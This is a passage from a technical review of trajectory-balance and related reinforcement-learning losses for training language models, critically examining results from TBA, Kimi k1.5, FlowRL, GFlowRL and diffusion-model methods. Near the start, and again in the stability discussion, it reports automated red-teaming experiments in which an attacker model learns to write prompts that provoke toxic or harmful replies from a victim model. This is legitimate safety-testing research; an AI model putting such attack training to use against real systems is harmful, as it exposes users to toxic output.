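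The speed-ups therefore come from the system as a whole. In the summarisation runs, TBA used three of its four processors to generate text, while Online DPO used one. The methods also differed in the number of responses per prompt, and the baseline scores came from earlier papers. A later version of the paper adds a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compares TBA with Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO. Bartoldson and colleagues report there that accuracy stays high as the data get older, with speed-ups of four times or more.

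The red-teaming experiment isolates the effect of asynchrony better, because its baseline also uses trajectory balance, but with a single process that alternates between writing and training. An attacker model learns to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from a victim model. Diversity here is the average distance in meaning between the prompts:

| Attacker | Method | Processors | Hours | Processor-hours | Diversity | Successful attacks, % |
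|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Single process | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.42 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 185.6 | 0.49 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Single process | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | TBA | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 0.35 | 98.1 |

TBA finished much sooner in every case, but with the Llama attacker it used more computation in total. With GPT-2, its attacks were clearly less diverse than those from the single process, which is a real drawback for a method whose appeal is variety. Using 64 processors recovered only part of the difference.

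Bartoldson and colleagues also varied m in the summarisation task. The win rate was 80% when 60% of the data were recent, 82% at 50%, and 67% at 40%. They conclude that on-policy data remain the most effective and that older data do little harm as long as the model also trains on enough recent responses. Three settings of one small model are not enough to establish the threshold for other tasks, but the drop at 40% is consistent with the argument about missing responses.

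### The squared loss of Kimi k1.5

A very similar loss trained a far more capable model. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored 77.5% on the AIME mathematics competition, about level with OpenAI's o1 at the time. Training proceeds in iterations. At the start of iteration i, the current model π_i becomes the reference model, and the aim is to maximise

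E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_i)

This is the RLHF objective with π_i in place of π_ref and τ = 1/β, so the best policy π* is a reward-tilted target:

π* = π_i · exp(r/τ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that holds for each response separately:

r − τ · log Z = τ · log(π*/π_i)

The Kimi Team points out that this makes off-policy data usable. To train the policy, the team puts π in place of π* and squares the difference between the two sides:

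L = ( r − τ · log Z − τ · log(π/π_i) )²

Dividing the expression in brackets by −τ gives log Z + log(π/π_i) − r/τ, which is the residual of trajectory balance with π_i as the reference model. The two losses differ only by the constant factor τ², as long as they use the same reference and the same log Z. In practice they use neither:

| Part of the residual | Trajectory balance for language models | Kimi k1.5 |
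|---|---|---|
| Policy | log π | log π |
| Reward | β · r | r/τ |
| Reference model | usually the frozen starting model | the model at the start of each iteration |
| log Z | a trained estimate, or the group average of log R − log π | the log of the group average of exp(r/τ), or the average reward divided by τ |
| Source of responses | any source that covers the possibilities | the model at the start of each iteration |

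The moving reference changes the policy that training approaches. If every iteration reached its target exactly, the policy after n iterations would be proportional to π₀ · exp(nr/τ), where π₀ is the starting model. On the hard problem, which the starting model solves in 1% of attempts, τ = 1 would give 2.7% correct solutions after one iteration, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. Although each iteration matches a distribution, repeated iterations approach pure reward maximisation, which agrees with the Kimi Team's stated goal of maximising the expected reward.

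The choice of estimate for log Z matters within each iteration. Since log R − log π equals r/τ − log(π/π_i), the group average in trajectory balance is the average reward divided by τ, minus the average of log(π/π_i). Kimi's simpler estimate keeps only the reward part. The two estimates agree at the start of an iteration, when the policy equals π_i and the omitted part is zero, but they diverge as the policy moves away from π_i. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the omitted part as a missing KL estimate and identifies the simplified loss with Advantage-induced Policy Alignment, a method from 2023.

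The exact target no longer minimises the loss when the average reward over τ is used to estimate log Z. On the hard problem with τ = 0.2 (β = 5), the true log Z is 0.91, but the estimate is 0.05. A policy at the exact target, with 60% correct solutions, therefore has a residual of −0.86 on every response and a loss of 0.73. If training can adjust only the odds of a correct solution, the loss is lowest, at about 0.06, when 16% of solutions are correct. On an easier problem, which the model already solves half the time, the loss is lowest when 96% of solutions are correct, compared with 99% at the exact target.

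*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves in general that the target gives zero loss when the baseline is exact, that other baselines may not keep the target as the optimum, and that the size of the error depends on how far the baseline is from the exact one. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats the distortion as an advantage, showing that the simplified loss makes more cautious updates, especially while the model solves few problems. In small groups, a single correct solution can also change the exact formula's estimate sharply. For eight attempts at the hard problem, the formula gives a log Z of 0 if every solution is wrong and 2.97 if one is correct, whereas the average-reward estimate rises only from 0 to 0.63.

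The same choice brings Kimi's loss close to standard reinforcement learning. Up to a constant factor, the update for each response follows

(r − r̄) · ∇log π − (τ/2) · ∇(log[π/π_i])²

where r̄ is the group's average reward. The expression before the minus sign is an ordinary policy gradient with a group baseline, and the rest pulls the policy back towards π_i. The Kimi Team calls the algorithm a variant of online policy mirror descent, a family of methods that repeatedly solve a regularised problem around the current policy. For the extension to off-policy data, the team cites 2017 work by Nachum and colleagues, who introduced path consistency learning that year. Neither description involves GFlowNets, so the resemblance to trajectory balance is one of form. Kimi k1.5 shows that a squared loss on whole responses can train a strong reasoning model. It is not evidence for sampling in proportion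 to a fixed target.

According to Xu, Lu and colleagues, the next model, Kimi K2, was also trained with policy mirror descent. They note how little open research had implemented the method. K2 is much larger. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* reports a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

### Other ways to use old data

*f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) provides the clearest recent result in favour of trajectory balance. It extends the loss to a family based on different divergences between policy and target. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, trained on mathematics problems with data 50 steps old. Standard GRPO did not work at that delay, so the baseline was PPO with several later stabilising changes, and its results were inconsistent across models. The trajectory-balance losses needed no clipping or importance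 weights. Each run lasted only 300 steps, with three runs per configuration.

Like trajectory balance, policy gradients can be made to train stably on old data. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate whenever a few importance weights dominate a batch, and choose the baseline that minimises the noise in off-policy updates. Their method remained stable with data 128 steps old. On a long tool-use task, it matched the performance of synchronous training in 40% of the time. The models and tasks differ from those in *f-Trajectory Balance*, so the longer delay doesn't show that this method is better.

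Some fixes do not need the older policy's probabilities. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the instability to an imbalance between good and bad responses. The group baseline makes the positive and negative advantages (reward minus baseline) add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each advantage by a log-probability. If the current policy assigns much lower probability to the bad responses in an old group than to the good ones, the bad responses dominate the loss. Dividing each response's loss by its average negative log-probability per token restores the balance.

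*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equals or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and uses samples more efficiently. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that the basic group-relative update already has an off-policy interpretation, which makes the division between on-policy and off-policy methods less sharp than their names suggest.

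Developers can also speed up training without using old responses. In *Periodic Asynchrony* (Lu and Luo, 2025), the generating processors receive the latest policy at the start of each iteration and pass on each response as they finish it. Training begins on the early responses while the processors are still writing the rest. Every response in an iteration comes from the same policy, so standard algorithms work unchanged.

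## What breaks when the method is applied to long reasoning, and how was it repaired?

The early experiments trained language models on texts of a few dozen tokens. In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues applied trajectory balance to worked solutions of up to about 8,000 tokens and ran into exploding gradients. The loss's residual includes the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), which is summed over every token in the response. If the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference model's by 0.01 per token, the log-ratio of an 8,000-token solution is 80, much larger than a reward term of 15. The update multiplies the residual by the gradient of log π, which is also a sum over tokens, so both factors can grow with the length of the response.

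FlowRL alters the loss to keep training stable. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft published GFlowRL, which removes one part of FlowRL and adds new ones. Both methods divide log-probabilities by length, a repair that makes the target distribution far sharper.

### FlowRL's loss, term by term

FlowRL minimises

L = w · ( log Z(x) + (1/|y|) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − β · r̂(x,y) )²

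where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Dividing by |y| turns the log-ratio into an average per token, so the 80 in the example above shrinks back to 0.01, and long and short responses contribute on the same scale.

FlowRL computes the reward r̂ by group normalisation, subtracting the rollout group's mean from the ordinary reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each group has eight responses. If four are correct, right answers get 1 and wrong answers get −1. If only one is correct, it gets about 2.6 and the others get about −0.4. Multiplied by β = 15, the gap between right and wrong is 30 in the first case and about 45 in the second. A solution's target weight therefore depends on how the other seven attempts at the same problem turned out.

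The small network described earlier, which trains alongside the policy, estimates log Z. The factor w is the importance weight π/π_old for the whole response, clipped between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where π_old is the policy that wrote the response. The weight is needed because training splits each batch of responses into several updates, and the policy has changed by the later ones. Without w, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 35.63% to 26.71%. A combined GFlowNet and PPO loss, which Zhu and colleagues adapted from work on image generation, reached 33.67%.

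The size of that drop is puzzling because trajectory balance has the correct optimum without importance weights, and clipping keeps these weights close to 1. If ε is 0.2, PPO's usual value, they range from 0.8 to 1.2. An error in log Z does more harm on old responses, as the previous section showed, but a 20% change in the weights would correct only part of it. The ablation shows that the recipe is sensitive to slightly old data, but not why.

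### Random numbers in place of log Z

Liu and colleagues examined the network that estimates log Z as a possible source of FlowRL's instability. In the public logs of one of the original runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, they found that 55 of 421 updates had a gradient norm above 10⁶, beginning at step 106. The median norm was about 1,100, while the average was 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL.

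FlowRL could still learn under these conditions, probably because training code normally rescales large gradients. Liu and colleagues list settings that cap the gradient norm at 1, so a gradient with a norm of 10⁶ moves the model no further than one with a norm of 1, though a few extreme terms may determine the direction of the update.

In their second test, mentioned earlier, they replaced the network's output with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and average accuracy rose by about half a point.

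Part of the explanation is that log Z acts as a baseline, so errors in it largely cancel when responses come from the current policy. FlowRL's normalisation explains the rest. Within every group that contains both right and wrong answers, the normalised rewards average zero, and multiplying them by β gives them a standard deviation of 15. The log-ratios per token are tiny. The network learns to predict the average of β·r̂ minus the log-ratio, which is therefore close to zero for easy and hard prompts alike. This leaves the network almost nothing to learn about the prompt, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is small compared with the scaled rewards' standard deviation of 15.

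The test shows that the network is redundant in a recipe that already centres its rewards. It is weaker evidence about methods that use raw rewards, where log Z differs greatly between prompts. Even within this recipe, the result depended on the model. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the noise variant scored 44.73% and the learned network 48.39%. On the smaller model, their averages differed by only half a point, but the noise variant scored 8 points higher on the AMC competition problems and 5 points lower on the Minerva science and mathematics questions. Differences this large on individual benchmarks make the half-point gap uninformative.

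FlowRL did not converge on two mixture-of-experts models, the Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. In these models, a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. The program that generates responses and the program that trains the model can differ slightly in their arithmetic, and a small difference can send a token to a different expert. The two programs then assign different probabilities to the same response even when they hold the same weights, which makes the data off-policy from the start. FlowRL also failed on a red-teaming task, in which an attacker model learns to provoke harmful replies and the reward is sparse and noisy.

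Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the log Z network too. However, their gradient comparison of FlowRL, GRPO and GFlowRL omits the noise variant, which is needed to show whether removing the network is enough to stabilise the gradients.

### GFlowRL's group mean and clip

GFlowRL replaces the network with the group average described earlier and then limits the residual. The "flow gap" g is the residual computed with π_old, the policy that wrote the responses, and GFlowRL clips it to lie between −ε_low and +ε_high. The loss becomes

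L = w · ( clip(g) + (1/|y|) · log [ π / π_old ] )²

In the first update on a batch, the second term is zero, so the clipped gap alone determines the update's size and direction. The importance weight now has only an upper limit, 1 + ε, so a response gets very little weight if the policy has become much less likely to generate it since it was sampled.

The scores below are averages over the same six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

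| Variant | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.02 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 |
| FlowRL without importance weights | 26.71 |
| FlowRL with random log Z | 36.19 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 |
| GFlowRL without the clip | 37.02 |
| One trained log Z for all prompts | 29.53 |
| "ConstantLogZ" | 25.34 |

Without the clip, GFlowRL is only 1.4 points better than FlowRL and 0.8 points better than FlowRL with random numbers. The group mean alone therefore accounts for little of the gain, as expected from the noise result. The clip appears to account for most of it, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues say that all their ablations ran for 100 steps, but the full method, with the default β of 8 in both cases, scores 40.92% in the clipping comparison and 38.2% in the comparison of β values. If the unclipped run lasted 100 steps and the clipped run lasted longer, the clip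 may add little more than a point.

The comparison with FlowRL has a similar weakness. The FlowRL scores match those of Zhu and colleagues on every benchmark, so they were probably taken from their paper. That paper used eight responses per prompt and sampled test answers at temperature 0.6 from the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability. GFlowRL's listed settings are sixteen responses, temperature 1 and the top 70%. A stricter cut-off removes unlikely tokens and can raise accuracy without any change in the model.

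*GFlowRL* reports a score of 25.34% in a row labelled "ConstantLogZ". Its main text attributes this poor result to the variance loss, although the label suggests a fixed log Z. A fixed log Z would not explain the score either, because it is equivalent to noise with no spread, and using noise for log Z reached 36% in FlowRL's recipe. The 25.34% is therefore weak evidence against the variance loss.

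As printed, the formula's uneven clip bounds leave more room to lower probabilities than to raise them, which also conflicts with the stated reason for the bounds. GFlowRL sets ε_high above ε_low, and Liu and colleagues say this lets training raise the probability of rarely sampled correct solutions more strongly than it lowers the probability of common ones. But a correct solution that the policy samples too rarely has a negative gap, and the tighter bound, ε_low, applies to negative gaps.

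There is better evidence that GFlowRL is stable than that any single component makes it so. It trained the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for 400 steps on programming problems without diverging, and it produced a working attacker in the red-teaming task. On the 235-billion-parameter model it ran for only 30 steps because of limited hardware. Those steps were stable, which is encouraging, but the trial was short: in the FlowRL run with exploding gradients, the first explosion came at step 106. GFlowRL also differs from FlowRL in its estimator, clip and importance weights, and both the clip and the importance weights could plausibly help with the mismatch that a router causes.

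### Two equations that do not match

The printed definition of the group mean contains a discrepancy. For a group of G responses, the estimate of log Z is

Ẑ = average of ( β·r + log π_ref − log π_old )

with no division by length. The residual that uses this estimate does divide:

Δ = Ẑ + (1/|y|) · log [ π / π_ref ] − β · r

Suppose that half the responses in a group are correct, β is 8, and every response has 1,000 tokens and a log-ratio of 20. The estimate is then 4 − 20 = −16. A correct response has a residual of about −24 and a wrong one about −16, so the loss pushes up the probability of both. If the estimate also divided the log-ratio by length, it would be 3.98, and the residuals would be −4 for a correct response and +4 for a wrong one.

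The two equations as printed cannot, in general, give a zero residual everywhere. When all responses have the same length, a zero residual would require the average log-ratio to equal itself divided by that length, so the average would have to be zero. This average is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so the two would have to be identical.

On-policy, an offset shared by all responses would ordinarily cancel. Length division breaks that rule as well. A constant c in the residual now contributes c · E_π[(1/|y|) · ∇log π] to the average gradient, up to a factor of 2, and

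E_π[ (1/|y|) · ∇log π ] = ∇ E_π[ 1/|y| ]

This is zero only if changing the policy leaves the average of 1/|y| unchanged. A positive error in log Z therefore pushes the policy towards longer responses, and a negative error towards shorter ones.

The appendix leaves this unclear. Its proof that the loss has the right optimum omits length division from both the residual and the estimate, so the two agree. A later remark restores the division in the residual but does not restate the estimate. The experiments very likely divided both. If they had divided only the residual, the offset in the example would put both residuals at the lower bound of a tight clip, and right and wrong answers would receive identical pushes. Such a method would be unlikely to raise accuracy by 18 points.

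### What length division does to the target

With the division in both places, the balance condition is the one given earlier for FlowRL, log(π/π_ref) = |y| · (β·r − Ẑ). Liu and colleagues show that if all responses have the same length L, this is the reward-tilted target at an inverse temperature of Lβ. With their default β of 8 and responses of 1,000 tokens, the true inverse temperature is 8,000. If a right answer and a wrong one are equally likely under the reference model, the right one is e⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the target, a number with almost 3,500 digits.

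When responses differ in length, Ẑ no longer affects them all equally. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and half of its correct solutions have 500 tokens and half have 1,000. All correct solutions earn a reward of 1, so an ordinary reward-tilted target would give each length half of the probability. With length division, the probabilities of the two groups add up to 1 when that of the shorter solutions is multiplied by about 14 and that of the longer ones by about 186, which makes the target 7% short solutions and 93% long ones.

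The preference for length is weaker on easier problems. If the reference model solves the problem half the time, the split is 39% to 61%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a length-dependent distortion but expect it to be limited because lengths vary only modestly within a rollout group. This argument is in tension with the purpose of length division, which Zhu and colleagues introduced to handle responses of varying length.

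### Is this still distribution matching?

Even a target this sharp can allow varied answers, because correct answers with equal rewards and equal lengths keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Raising β from 8 to 8,000 hardly changes such a target, since at 8 it already gives little probability to wrong answers on any problem that the reference model solves reasonably often. However, the method loses the ability to match graded rewards, because at 8,000 a program that earns 0.01 less than another becomes e⁸⁰ times less likely.

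The experiments with different values of β agree with this picture for GFlowRL:

| β | FlowRL accuracy, % | GFlowRL accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 37.9 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 37.2 |
| 8 | – | 38.2 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| 15 | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| 30 | 35.1 | – |

A fifteenfold change in β changes GFlowRL's accuracy by less than two points. FlowRL is more sensitive when β is small, possibly because the rewards are then smaller relative to the erratic output of its log Z network.

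Training must also approach the target within a few hundred updates, and dividing by length weakens the part of the loss that preserves variety. Suppose the policy produces one correct 1,000-token solution ten times too often relative to another. Their log-ratios, and so their residuals in plain trajectory balance, differ by log 10, or 2.3. With β = 8, the reward term differs by 8 between right and wrong answers. Dividing by length shrinks the 2.3 to 0.0023 but leaves the 8 unchanged, so the pressure to restore balance among correct answers becomes about 3,500 times weaker than the pressure to avoid wrong ones.

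The weak term would act alone in a group where every answer is correct, but GFlowRL's settings include an accuracy-based filter on groups. Such filters normally discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

The clip further reduces the target's role. Liu and colleagues note that the clip has no effect at the target, where every gap is zero. But a wrong answer in a half-correct group would reach a gap of zero only if the policy made its average token about 50 times less likely than the reference model does, and such an answer would never appear in a group. They list clip bounds of 0.2 and 0.28, which are also common for GRPO's probability ratios, so it is unclear whether these bounds apply to the flow gap. If they do, gaps of −4 and +4 become −0.2 and +0.28, and β has almost no influence on the update. The method would then reward right answers and penalise wrong ones by fixed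 amounts, which is close to an ordinary policy gradient.

The most direct evidence that GFlowRL matches distributions comes from a synthetic test in which Liu and colleagues trained samplers on a target made of three bell-shaped clusters in a 100-dimensional space. After 100 steps, GRPO fitted the target best. By step 500, about the length of a language-model training run, GRPO had begun to collapse onto one cluster, while GFlowRL spread its samples over several. FlowRL and its random-number variant produced nearly uniform samples that did not reflect the clusters.

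The test shows that a group mean can guide a sampler towards several modes in a few hundred steps. We can learn little from it about long text, because points in space have no length to divide by, so the weakening described above cannot occur. The FlowRL result is a bigger problem for the general argument, because it shows that better accuracy is no sign that a method has matched its target. FlowRL improved a language model's accuracy by more than 12 points, yet it failed to match the distribution at all on the synthetic problem over a similar number of steps.

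### Diffusion language models: one residual or many

Two ways to handle long responses are dividing by length and splitting the residual into smaller pieces. The clearest comparison of the two comes from diffusion language models. These models start with every position in the answer masked and fill in some positions at each step, in an order that can vary, until the text is complete. The same text can therefore be produced along many paths, and its exact probability is a sum over all of them, which has too many terms to compute.

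*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) introduced a trajectory-balance loss for these models, called TraFL. It replaces the exact log-probability of a finished answer with the average log-probability the model assigns to the original tokens when random ones are masked. This is again a per-token quantity, so TraFL already divides by length. A small network estimates log Z for each prompt.

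Ahmadi and colleagues motivate TraFL with a problem they call trajectory locking. The reward depends only on the finished answer, so nothing in the objective keeps several paths in use. Whichever path training happens to sample first receives the reward, becomes more likely and so receives more updates. A target that includes the reference model's distribution over paths gives the other paths a definite share of the probability.

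Ahmadi and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about the value of a learned log Z. They argue that an estimate from the current rollouts can only compare those rollouts with each other, so once the rollouts have narrowed, it can't show that anything is missing. This is correct in principle, since a group mean gives identical answers a residual of zero. But how much a learned log Z helps depends on its accuracy, and the noise experiment suggests that a network trained for a few hundred steps may not estimate it accurately.

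TraFL trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Across four benchmarks at two answer lengths, it raised Pass@5 by 2.0 points on average and was the only method tested that improved on the starting model in every case. On the mathematics problems, a language-model judge rated TraFL's correct solutions more varied than the starting model's in 12.4% of cases and less varied in 5.1%, with ties in the rest. A model that solves more problems also has more correct samples per problem, which could produce part of this difference without any change in how it allocates probability.

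Singh and Belilovsky (2026), in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths*, replaced the single residual with one for each step. Their method, PACT, trains a small network to give every partly filled answer s a potential f(s). Ideally, f is

f(s) = log E_ref[ exp(β·r) | s ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the reference model might complete s. For a finished answer, f is β·r. For the fully masked answer, it is log Z. When the model moves from s to s′ by filling in some tokens, the residual is

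δ = log [ π(new tokens | s) / π_ref(new tokens | s) ] − f(s′) + f(s)

When a step improves the prospects of a good answer, its probability should rise above the reference model's by the same factor as the potential rises. This is detailed balance, measured relative to the reference model. If the residuals also include the choice of positions, adding them over all the steps cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves the trajectory balance residual. But errors can cancel in this sum too. If one step has a residual of 3 and the next has −3, the whole answer appears balanced although neither step is.

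Local losses usually pass the reward back only one step at a time. PACT avoids this by also training the potential of each sampled state directly towards the final reward of the answer it led to. This biases the potential. If half the completions of a state are correct and β is 10, the ideal potential is about 9.3, but the observed values average 5. Singh and Belilovsky acknowledge that this moves the optimum from the reward-tilted target towards an ordinary estimate of expected reward. PACT also doesn't train the order of filling, because doing so lowered accuracy.

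They compared PACT with TraFL on GSM8K, using the same starting model, reward, sampling procedure and budget of 900 batches. Each TraFL score is the best that any checkpoint reached:

| Method | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Before training | 79.2 |
| TraFL, β = 0.05 | 81.5 |
| TraFL, β = 1 | 83.4 |
| TraFL, β = 10 | 72.0 |
| PACT | 89.1 |

With β = 1, TraFL peaked at step 300 and then declined, while PACT was still improving at step 775. Over the last third of training, PACT led the two better TraFL settings by 8.6 and 12.8 points.

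The failures at different values of β illustrate the problem with using a residual per token. TraFL's β of 0.05 corresponds to PACT's setting of 10 for a whole answer, and at that value the reward signal for each token was smaller than the noise in the estimated log-probabilities. At β = 1, the signal was large enough to learn from, but the target required a difference of about 0.7 per token between right and wrong answers, which over 256 tokens amounts to an inverse temperature of roughly 180. At β = 10, the inverse temperature was about 1,900, and the reward collapsed. PACT applies its β to the whole path, and its best accuracy stayed between 86.0% and 89.1% over a tenfold range of values.

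The comparison is between two complete methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of splitting the residual. PACT computes the probability of each step exactly, whereas TraFL relies on a noisy estimate for the whole answer. TraFL also kept its original learning-rate schedule, which peaked at three times PACT's rate and might have contributed to TraFL's late decline. Singh and Belilovsky wrote their own implementation of TraFL, tried only three widely spaced values of β, and scored single answers, whereas the original results used five attempts. A left-to-right model can compute the probability of a whole response exactly, so a single residual may work better on such a model than it did on a diffusion model.

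## Are the answers more accurate and more varied than with reward maximisation?

On average, FlowRL and GFlowRL produce more accurate answers than PPO and GRPO, and a language-model judge rates their answers as more varied. The results are uneven, however, and most of the evidence comes from two papers that share authors and baseline figures.

### Where the lead in mathematics comes from

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with FlowRL, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, a simpler policy-gradient method. They used the same competition-style problems, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for every method. They then drew 16 answers to each problem in six test benchmarks and averaged the accuracy (Avg@16). Liu and colleagues later tested GFlowRL on the same benchmarks. The table splits these into two groups: the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions, and MATH-500, Minerva and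 Olympiad. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 7B: AIME, AMC | 7B: other three | 7B: all six | 32B: AIME, AMC | 32B: other three | 32B: all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4 | 33.6 | 23.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 35.7 | 32.5 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 26.7 | 37.3 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| FlowRL | 26.9 | 44.3 | 35.6 | 39.9 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| GFlowRL | 31.6 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 39.7 | 61.1 | 50.4 |

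FlowRL's advantage over the better of the two baselines comes entirely from MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad. On the 32-billion-parameter model, PPO beat FlowRL on AIME 2024 (26.9% to 24.0%), and both PPO and GRPO beat it on AMC 2023. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL was ten points behind GRPO on AMC. The AIME results are too close to rank the methods, since each year's test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. FlowRL's small lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 with the smaller model disappeared when Zhu and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem instead of 16.

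The baselines' scores on the other three benchmarks look suspiciously low. GRPO raised the smaller model's accuracy on AMC from 30.8% to 64.5%, but on MATH-500 only from 54.5% to 57.1%. On the larger model, GRPO lowered the Minerva score from 27.0% to 19.0%, and REINFORCE++ lowered both Minerva and MATH-500 scores. Models trained with GRPO do not usually score higher on AMC than on MATH-500. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports 63.3% on AMC and 76.3% on MATH-500 for a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters, although that model was trained on problems from the same collection as MATH-500.

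The format of the answers may explain this. The answers in AIME, the AMC test set and the training problems are all integers, while the other three benchmarks also ask for fractions, formulas and quantities with units. A model trained only on integer answers could solve a problem and then write the result in a form that the checker rejects. Neither paper analyses the errors in enough detail to test this. If this explanation is right, FlowRL's main benefit was that it preserved more of the starting model's abilities, which is useful but different from discovering more ways to solve a problem.

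GFlowRL's tables reuse FlowRL's baseline figures for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, but the two papers list different settings for group size and test sampling. This makes the 8.4-point lead over GRPO at 7 billion parameters less reliable, as it does the comparison with FlowRL. The mixture-of-experts results do not have this problem, because Zhu and colleagues did not test those models, so there were no earlier figures to reuse.

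| Model | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 74.5 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 81.3 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

GFlowRL leads GRPO by 2.5 points on the smaller of these models and by 0.95 on the larger one. Some of the decline may be a ceiling effect, since GFlowRL solved 99.7% of AMC problems with the larger model. On the 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL had trained for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100, which Liu and colleagues present as a sign of efficiency. GRPO's score after 30 steps would test that claim, because a run can reach its best accuracy early. The tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so a lead of less than one point could be due to chance.

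Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao co-wrote both papers, so GFlowRL is not an independent replication of FlowRL. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) introduces PACED-RL, which uses the learned partition function to estimate how difficult each problem is for the current model. On AIME, PACED-RL improved single-answer accuracy by up to 29.1% over GRPO and up to 40.0% over FlowRL. If both figures come from the same model, FlowRL was about 8% less accurate than GRPO in that test. These maximum gains may come from different models, but a deficit on AIME would fit the competition results above.

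### Programming

For programming, Zhu and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions. LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+ test whether programs run correctly. Codeforces rates a model on the same scale as human competitors.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, Avg@16 | LiveCodeBench, Pass@16 | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+, Avg@16 |
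|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7 | 49.5 | 887 | 80.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.5 | 52.7 | 1208 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 52.3 | 1314 | 80.1 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 54.5 | 1403 | 82.3 |
| FlowRL | 37.4 | 56.3 | 1549 | 83.3 |
| GFlowRL | 38.6 | 58.1 | 1646 | 84.9 |

FlowRL beat the reward-maximising methods on every programming measure, a more consistent result than in mathematics. The baselines were again uneven, as GRPO and REINFORCE++ both left the model worse at HumanEval+ than before training. GFlowRL's baseline figures again come from the earlier paper. Liu and colleagues list two configurations for this model, one with a context of 8,000 tokens and one that grows from 16,000 to 32,000. Zhu and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so a longer limit could account for some of GFlowRL's lead.

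Liu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter GFlowRL model with DeepCoder, a stronger baseline from outside the two teams. DeepCoder is an open model trained with an improved version of GRPO. They used DeepCoder's starting model, training data and two-stage schedule, but trained for 400 steps instead of 600. GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, against 1936 for DeepCoder and 1904 for FlowRL. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, two reasoning models from around the start of 2025, had ratings of 1891 and 2073.

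GFlowRL's advantage looks much larger in the problem-by-problem results than in the ratings. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 108 that DeepCoder did not, and DeepCoder solved two that GFlowRL did not. In total, GFlowRL solved 63% of the problems and DeepCoder 37%. This gap is surprising for two models only 112 rating points apart. In one published example, GFlowRL succeeded in 93% of its attempts and DeepCoder in none, but the DeepCoder answer shown contains no executable code. Unfinished or badly formatted answers may therefore explain part of the difference, as they may in mathematics.

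### A language model as the judge of variety

To measure variety, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini all 16 responses to each AIME problem and asked for a score from 1 to 5. The score depends mainly on how many responses use the most common approach. It is 1 if 14 or more share that approach, 2 if 11 to 13 do, 3 if 7 to 10 do, 4 if 4 to 6 do, and 5 if 3 or fewer do. Liu and colleagues used the same scale with a judge they call GPT-o4-mini and averaged five rounds of judging.

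| Method | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1.11 | – |
| GRPO | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| PPO | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| FlowRL | 2.28 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | – | 3.93 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that FlowRL roughly doubled the diversity of the baselines. Ratios mean little on a scale that starts at 1, so the category descriptions are more informative. FlowRL's score of 2.28 is close to the category in which 11 to 13 of the 16 responses share an approach. Its answers were more varied than PPO's, but usually still followed one main method. GFlowRL's score of 3.93 suggests that only about 4 to 6 of the responses shared an approach.

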